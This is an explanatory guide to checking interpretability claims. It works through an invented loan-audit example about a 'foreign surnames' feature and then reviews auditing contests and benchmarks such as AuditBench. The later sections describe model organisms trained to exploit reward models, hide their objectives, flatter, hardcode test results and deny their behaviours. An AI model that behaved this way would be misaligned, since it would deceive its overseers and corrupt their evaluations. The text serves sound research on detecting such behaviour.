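All six use the same invented finding. A bank has fine-tuned an open-weight model to recommend whether to "approve" or "decline" loan applications. An auditor trains a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's activations and looks at a declined application from a Mr Okafor. At the last token before the recommendation, the dashboard shows strong activity in a feature labelled "foreign surnames". The auditor writes in a draft report that the model declined the application because of the applicant's surname.

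### How often an alarm is false

The value of an alarm depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the recommendations that a surname influenced and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. If surnames influence 1 recommendation in 100, the numbers for 10,000 applications are:

| | Surname had an influence | Surname had none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
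| Alarms | 90 | 495 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. If surnames influenced 1 recommendation in 5, 82% of the same detector's alarms would be real. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how common the problem is, as well as the detector's error rates.

False alarms also add up when an auditor checks many tokens. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent tokens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The 50-token measure of unspoken test awareness has this problem. Requiring at least three positive tokens would lower the figure to 1.4%. But tokens in the same text aren't independent, so false alarms tend to cluster, and both figures could be well off. The auditor can measure the true rate by applying the complete rule to texts that lack what it is meant to detect.

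Searching a dictionary has the same effect. If the auditor compared all 16,384 features between approved and declined applications, about 819 would differ at p < 0.05 even if none were related to the decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake using a language model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several of the model's activation patterns correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

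The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. An auditor can also search one set of applications for the most interesting feature, then test only that feature on another set.

### 1. State the claim and what would refute it

The draft claim about Mr Okafor is hard to test, because it combines what the model represents with what the model does. A better version has two parts:

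- On this bank's forms, replacing a common local surname with a foreign one raises the feature's strength at the last token of the prompt.
- That rise lowers the log-odds of "approve" over "decline".

The first part is wrong if swapping surnames leaves the feature unchanged. The second is wrong if removing the feature affects the recommendation no more than an arbitrary change of the same size does. The auditor should write down these conditions, with thresholds, before collecting more data.

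Separating the parts of a claim helps avoid treating what a tool can decode as evidence of what the model computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this error. The dashboard reading supports only the first part of the loan claim, but the draft report stated the second.

### 2. Repeat the reading

The auditor takes 40 new applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that the applicant is called Taylor in one and Okafor in the other. The feature is stronger in the "Okafor" copy in 36 of the 40 pairs. If the surname made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 10 million tries. The auditor chose the feature beforehand, so does not need to correct for 16,384 tests. Repeating the test with other surnames and a reworded form would show whether the result depends on one name or one layout.

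The tool may also give a different reading the second time. A verbalizer samples its text, so the auditor can generate several explanations of the same activation. For a sparse autoencoder, the auditor can repeat the training from different random starting values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this 96 times on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of runs, but many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

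The unstable features were active less often and affected the model's predictions less. Their labels mostly described surface patterns, such as a string of letters. But together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so when a feature doesn't reappear, the new dictionary may only have divided that region differently. The matching rule can also treat two different features as the same one. In the invented dictionary with two-number activations, "city" and "capital city" have a similarity of 0.8 and would count as a match, so an auditor should also read the matching feature's examples.

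A label's score needs the same check. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the labels' wording. These choices accounted for most of the variation in scores.

### 3. Run controls

A control is a case where the auditor expects no effect. For example, changing "Taylor" to "Harris" alters the form as much as changing it to "Okafor" but introduces no foreign name. If the feature rose as much for "Harris" as for "Okafor", it would be responding to something other than the foreign name.

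A second control is to take the same reading from the original model, before the bank's training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested models deliberately trained to have odd behaviours. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, relevant features were active above the noise level, but they were also active above it in the original model, which never had that training. In the loan case, suppose the original model has the "foreign surnames" feature at the same strength. Then the auditor can't attribute the feature to the bank's training, although that training may have taught the model to use it in its recommendations.

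The third control replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and repeats the whole analysis. Random weights contain no information about loans or surnames, so if the tool still produces a similar reading, the reading comes from the text, the network's architecture or the tool. Two well-known results, one on image classifiers and one on language models, show what this control can reveal and how it can mislead.

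A saliency map is an attribution display for images, with shading over pixels instead of words. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly changed even when every layer was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model.

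Multiplying the gradient by the input is a method also common for text. When it was tested on one photograph, the bird stayed recognisable in the display of scores through many rounds of randomisation, but the correlation between the old and new scores, with their plus and minus signs kept, fell to zero almost at once. An auditor who runs this control should therefore compare the signed scores and not rely on how the displays look.

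Two replies question conclusions drawn from the test about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the test images mostly showed one centred object. A random network's map may highlight that object, and a correct map for the trained model would then look the same. They built new tasks from pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one picture determined the answer. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random models and highlighted the correct picture.

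Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score, because one noise map never resembles another. Randomising only the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact, particularly where connections carry activations past those layers, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they covered parts of images to see which parts the model needed, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients, which had passed the test.

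Neither reply disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. The control can still be used to reject a particular reading, provided that a trained and an untrained model should differ on the prompt. For a transformer, the auditor should randomise all the layers, because the residual stream carries activations past every module.

**Sparse autoencoders.** In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to nearly chance, as they should, when the researchers gave each token new random numbers every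 time it appeared.

Even in a random network, a token starts from the same embedding each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word, and such features are easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models covered more tokens in later layers. They claim only that the average label score doesn't show whether autoencoders find more in a trained model. The gap between trained and random was wider at smaller model sizes, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess models had found that trained versions did better.

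Later work supports the view that the choice of measure matters. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with human annotations of images, and its matching scores dropped sharply for an untrained autoencoder. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 concepts directly in models' activations, without an autoencoder. It found none in random versions of Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in a random version of Mistral.

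Other results broaden the concern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They froze the feature directions at their random starting values in one version and let them move only slightly in another.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
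| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Given these scores, an auditor can't defend a feature by citing its dictionary's good benchmark results. The scores don't make the features of the partly random autoencoders meaningless, though, because the non-random part of each one could still learn.

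For the loan finding, the auditor trains another autoencoder on a randomised copy of the bank's model. Suppose this autoencoder has a feature for "Okafor" that is active on the name itself, but none that responds to many foreign surnames or stays active until the end of the form. The original reading then reflects something the bank's model learned. A feature for one name would have failed this control, because the autoencoder trained on the randomised copy has one too.

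### 4. Seek a second method

A second method helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If another detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes rechecked the alarms in the first table, it would confirm 81 real cases and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms would be real. If both detectors made the same mistakes, that share would stay at 15%.

A probe for foreign surnames would be a poor choice here because it reads the same activations as the autoencoder and could succeed just because the surname is in the prompt. An attribution graph would be better because it traces what influenced the answer. Anthropic's researchers used one to check the verbalizer in the case of the rigged calculator. A test that doesn't look inside the model is better still. The auditor returns to the 40 pairs and finds that the log-odds of approval are 0.30 lower on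 average for the "Okafor" copies, which would lower an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 43%.

The same test shows an error in the draft report. Mr Okafor's own application had log-odds of −1.5, and changing his surname to Taylor raises them only to −1.2. His surname counted against him, but it didn't decide the outcome, because "decline" is still the more likely output with the name Taylor.

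### 5. Intervene

So far the auditor knows that the surname raises the feature and that the surname lowers the chance of approval. To test whether the feature connects the two, the auditor removes it from the activation at the last token and lets the model continue:

h′ = h − z · d

where z is the feature's strength and d its direction. Across the "Okafor" copies, this raises the log-odds of approval by 0.25 on average.

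Almost any change to an activation alters the output somewhat, so the auditor needs to know what an arbitrary change of the same size would do. For this random-direction control, the auditor replaces d with a random direction r of the same length, subtracts z · r instead, and repeats this with 99 different directions. If k of N random directions have an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

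p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Suppose the random effects run from −0.06 to 0.07. None reaches 0.25, so p is 1/100. With only 20 random directions, p could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applied stricter versions of this control to steering vectors made by contrasting examples of opposite behaviours. Besides random directions of equal length, it tested vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. The real vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had effects near zero.

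A steering vector can have a larger effect than a random direction even when its label doesn't explain the effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore also compared steering vectors with meaningful directions of the same length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 and the alternatives at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three other meaningful directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. With only the random control, an auditor would have attributed the Qwen result to the vector's labelled meaning. The loan auditor should therefore also remove other features, such as "street names" or "occupations", by the same amount. *SteerCheck* (2026) also distinguishes between showing that steering changes the output and showing that the change is due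 to the labelled direction in particular.

A successful steering intervention can make a model behave in ways it never would on its own. The steering vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were much larger than natural changes in the models' activations. When the researchers swapped the answer labels without changing the task, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests that steering favoured a particular output instead of recreating the model's normal work on the task. The loan auditor can run the same check by asking the model to answer "A" or "B" and then swapping what the letters mean.

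Keeping the change small makes the result more relevant to normal use. The auditor could lower the feature only to its strength in the matching "Taylor" copy, a level the model reaches by itself. Even then, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that replacing part of an activation can work by switching on a different pathway from the one the model normally uses. The model may also have several routes to the same answer, so a successful test doesn't show that the auditor has found the only one.

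A reading can still be right even if removing the feature changes nothing. Other parts of the network can compensate for the missing one, or the auditor may have intervened after the model had used the information. When steering from "rabbit" to "mouse" often failed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested that the plan might matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or have been imperfectly reconstructed from the explanation.

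The direction may also be poor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the examples used to build a vector point in different directions. Nadaf notes that steering can push individual examples the wrong way, so an average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. The auditor should look at the result for each example and also remove something that must matter, such as the feature for the applicant's income. If that has no effect either, the test is too weak to be evidence against the reading.

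### 6. Predict new cases

Steps 1 to 5 all used forms much like the one that prompted the claim. An explanation that fits them may fail elsewhere, and several incompatible explanations may fit them equally well. The auditor therefore writes down predictions for new cases before running the model:

- Foreign surnames that the auditor has not yet tried will lower the log-odds of approval.
- The gap will disappear when the form shows only an applicant number.
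- It will return if the surname appears only in an email address.
- Where a foreign surname barely raises the feature, it will barely lower the log-odds.

The last prediction tests whether the feature predicts anything beyond what the surname does. Suppose the auditor uses the feature to predict whether approval will become less likely in 100 new pairs, and is right in 81. A rule that always predicts "less likely" is right in 78. A difference of three pairs could easily be chance, so the auditor hasn't shown that the feature adds anything.

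The final report can say that foreign surnames lowered the chance of approval in tests on this bank's forms, and that removing one feature reversed most of the effect. It should also say that the feature did not clearly improve predictions, and that Mr Okafor's application would have failed under either name. The bank can act on the surname effect regardless of what the feature means.

### What the report should record

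Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims about model internals to be falsifiable and reproducible. Besides the model version, full input and software settings that any measurement of logprobs needs, another auditor would need the following to repeat the reading:

- **The claim:** its first wording, the conditions that would have refuted it, and every later change.
- **The search:** how many features, layers, tokens and texts the auditor examined, including those that showed nothing.
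- **The reading:** the layer, token position, raw value and threshold, with the reason for choosing that threshold.
- **The tool:** the exact dictionary, probe or verbalizer, its training data and random starting values, and for labels, the model and examples that produced them.
- **The controls:** every comparison and its result. For random weights, this includes which layers the auditor randomised and whether the embeddings stayed the same.
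- **The error rates:** the false-alarm rate of the complete rule on texts without the problem, the share of real cases it catches, and the assumed frequency of the problem.
- **The intervention:** the direction, layer, position and size of the change, the number and type of control directions, and the result for each example.
- **The predictions:** all of them, with their dates and outcomes, including the failures.

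If a bank's data is confidential, the auditor can publish invented forms that produce the same reading, so others can at least test the method on the same model.

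## Testing whether the tools help auditors

A tool's reading can pass every check and still not help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Auditing contests test whether a tool helps such an auditor. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour (a "model organism") and give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Only some of the auditors get the tool, and the researchers compare how often each group finds the behaviour.

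### The 2025 contest

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues held a contest in 2025 that later studies have built on. Their model organism exploited its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this behaviour. It first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferences for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

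*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier work on this model also depended crucially on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the Oxford documents. The result is weak evidence that reading activations would be enough to detect the objective.

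Because a team that knows the answer can't take part again, Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the people with language-model agents and ran the contest on the same model. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model organism's training data, but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

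### AuditBench's models and automated auditor

AuditBench extends the test from one model to 56. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Flattery and self-promotion appear in many of the model's answers, while behaviours such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback need a particular context.

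The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of these models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. The basic version of this training used answers rewritten to reveal nothing. A stricter version, called KTO, also penalised the original answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and the two versions of this further training gives 56 models.

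The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every condition, it could set instructions for the model and hold conversations with it. In every condition except the default, it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a grading model judged that any of them matched. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each condition, for a total of 896 runs per condition.

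This scoring is generous because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Since all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the benchmark also can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report one in a normal model.

### Success by tool

The most successful tools gave the agent a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for the audited model and collected its answers. These tools did not read activations.

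| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model continues an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| None | The agent chats with the model | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | The agent writes its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
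| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A vector pushes the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

Text completion succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but its success depended heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. The rate was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, which leaves an average of about 31% on those trained on conversations. Continuing raw text resembles training on documents, so the tool may have worked by making the document-trained models reproduce their training material.

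The benchmark also covered five white-box tools: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect also depended on the group, but varied much less than the effect of text completion with a helper.

| The model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Average change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Basic | +6.7 points |
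| Conversations | Basic | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Across all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out, partly because honesty steering lowered success by 13 points. The other four white-box tools must therefore have raised it by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and steering with a vector derived from confessions did best, each beating the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group.

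A tool that performs poorly on average can still help auditors find a particular behaviour. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The default agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. An agent with a sparse autoencoder found it in 8, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The figure was 14 with activation oracles and 15 when prefilling with a helper. The researchers had used this model while developing the tools, so this example may overstate how well the tools work.

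No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. User persona sampling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. When asked to write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

The agent saw lens, autoencoder and oracle readings, each taken at a single layer, from 50 general prompts. The results cover only this way of using the tools, and an auditor who applied them to a suspicious answer might learn more.

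### Why good evidence may not help

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues ran quick tests to see whether the outputs were informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and examine three causes.

Agents often failed to use a tool or used it badly. They never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper model. Prefilling is meant to push the model away from its usual answers, but agents often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved much of this problem by producing varied prompts automatically.

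Noisy tools also drew agents away from methods that worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent did. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised. With Petri, success fell from 60 to 37 of 64 runs on the four models that withheld information to protect animals, but rose from 17 to 41 of 64 on the four that deferred to users who were wrong. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which agents then investigated.

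In other cases, the agent saw relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model hardcoded test results for impossible programming problems to make its code appear to work. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hardcoded results. Agents also misread evidence from black-box tools. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

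These causes need different remedies. A better interface can get an agent to use a tool, and stricter filtering can reduce false leads, but the agent must still work out which of many possible behaviours a true clue points to. Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered the autoencoder and oracle outputs in several stages, because the raw outputs were too long and noisy to use. They expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

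### The contest for natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the model organism from the 2025 contest. They built the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the paper about that contest. Depending on the condition, the agent could prompt the model organism, read NLA explanations, inspect sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. They trained both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents.

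To win, the agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text, including the Oxford documents | No gain over search alone | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

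According to Anthropic's announcement, when the agent had no access to training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The paper's discussion of the results also attributes the improvement to NLAs but doesn't give these percentages.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read NLA explanations that linked this to "known reward model biases" or something similar. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found, so they helped mainly by suggesting a common cause.

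Agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the data. Those with all the data tended to search the later training data, where they expected a fault to originate, and missed the Oxford documents. Many of those with only the pretraining text searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. An auditor with access to training data should therefore search all of it before turning to activations.

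At a success rate of 12%, the agent would succeed at least once in ten independent runs 72% of the time, compared with at most 26% of the time at a rate of 3%. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer would still have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

The grading rule affects these figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with the automated grader from Bricken and colleagues' contest. They found that it gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit evidence from internals. They also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rule until the grader matched their judgements. They then froze the rule and applied it to every run.

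The change was reasonable, since an agent without training data could hardly have won under a rule that favoured evidence from the data. But the tool's developers wrote the new clause and adjusted it using 22 reports, so agreement on those reports is not an independent test. The grader also knew that the model exploited reward models, whereas an auditor who saw "known reward model biases" in an NLA explanation would first have to rule out confabulation. The wins therefore show that the right idea appeared in a report, but not that an auditor would have had good reason to believe it.

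Two choices may have favoured the NLA. It was a copy of the model organism, so it may already have contained information about the Oxford paper that the sparse autoencoder lacked. The researchers also placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer couldn't use that feature to choose the layer.

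The results are also not comparable with Bricken and colleagues' success rates, because the agent and its software were different.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A contest needs a planted behaviour because researchers have to know the right answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid planting one by studying behaviour that arises without special training. They test whether a tool helps someone predict what a model would do if the prompt were changed. Anyone can check the prediction by running the changed prompt.

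Their automated pipeline, called CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have another model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Let an agent change the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 separate experiments, and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each change.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

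In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma's answer gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular change to the prompt would alter how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. A predictor agent read the original conversation and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where random guessing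 scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The overall result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also didn't help to use more tool calls, use more token positions, or have another model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings. The team includes lead developers of both activation oracles and NLAs, who had little reason to want this result.

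The predictors did use what the tools showed. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", though the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations described a list of famous streamers, which misled the predictor into thinking that the default setting didn't matter. In other cases, the explanations corrected the predictor.

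NLA explanations lowered Opus 4.8's accuracy from 73% to 63% on claims where the change mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% where it didn't, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Most of the answers that changed moved towards "no effect".

The tool's output may not connect a cause to a behaviour even when the activations contain both. A judging model found an NLA explanation that stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were more common but mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. Adding them to predictions based on the conversation raised AUROC by 0.001.

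Karvonen and colleagues also question how useful NLAs are as a source of ideas. They gave older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the NLA paper, including Claude's switch from English to Russian, but left out the causes. For each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the cause in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor should therefore ask a language model for guesses before paying for an NLA. The test may make guessing look easier than it is, though, because the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

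The study is a limited guide to real audits. Someone who can run a changed prompt doesn't need a tool to predict the result, so the study uses these predictions as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The claims also cover only behaviour with a clear cause in the prompt. Predictors could read activations but not change them, since steering or patching would have been close to running the experiment, so the result doesn't apply to auditors who use those methods.

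### Activation oracles with automated auditors

Activation oracles did better in their developers' tests than when an agent used them. In AuditBench, they were among the best white-box tools, but that advantage was fragile. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 points on conversation-trained models with the stricter training against confession. In the prediction study, oracles did not help any predictor.

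*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that researchers similarly struggled to get much use from oracles on safety-relevant tasks. In response, *Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes some of the poor scores to how people asked and graded the questions. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was only 50%. The relative scores of "yes" and "no" still separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had extracted information that its written answers did not show.

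Asking an oracle the same question several times and checking for agreement can make its answers more reliable. In a test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and kept a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases passed. An auditor can use this rule to reduce false leads, which were one cause of failure in AuditBench, but no contest result here shows that it would raise an agent's success rate.

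### Planted and natural behaviours

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to read from the model's internals, because narrow training on one topic can leave that topic active even when the prompt is unrelated. An auditor can then look for a concept that doesn't belong, such as a secret word at the start of an unrelated answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this strategy fails for the natural behaviours they studied, because the cause is already in the prompt and nothing looks out of place.

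*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much the training method matters. The researchers planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given behaviour about equally often. This let them compare how readable a behaviour was without differences in its strength affecting the comparison.

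They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Results varied widely with the training method, the behaviour and the model family, and a training method that made one behaviour easy to read didn't reliably do so for another. The most realistic method, which mixed the examples into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards, often produced models that were harder to read. Models trained on another model organism's answers were generally much harder still.

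If real faults arise in a similar way, contests with narrowly trained models overstate what the tools can do. The evidence comes from small models with simple habits, so how much the contests overstate the tools' usefulness on large models is unknown. AuditBench acknowledges the same weakness in its own models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking model organisms against several criteria, including whether their activations and written reasoning look natural.

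A real fault may also be easier to find than the one in PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant that learned to deny a behaviour invented for the test, because nobody trained the model to hide the real fault. Even after PRISM-4's training, behaviour such as flattery was visible in ordinary answers. A real fault might also have several causes that a short description couldn't capture, and a contest that gives credit for naming one behaviour can't measure progress on such a case.

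### Automated auditors and people

Automated auditors can repeat a contest thousands of times, which human teams can't do. But their failures may be due more to the agent than to the tool. The agent in AuditBench was a small model that often didn't use the text completion tool, and a person who had chosen that tool might have used it more. A person could also notice the programming clue and ask about hardcoded tests.

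A human auditor might do worse in other ways. An agent can read hundreds of explanations without tiring, and the experiments with highlighted text and code show that people can follow misleading highlights. AuditBench's results therefore can't serve as an estimate of human success, which could be higher or lower.

An audit team can run its own small contest before relying on a tool. The contest should include unmodified models and model organisms made by several training methods, and the auditors should not know which is which. Half the auditors would use the new tool, and the other half would spend the same time and money on ordinary prompting. The team should count false accusations as well as correct findings, and require each auditor to submit one conclusion with evidence rather than several guesses.
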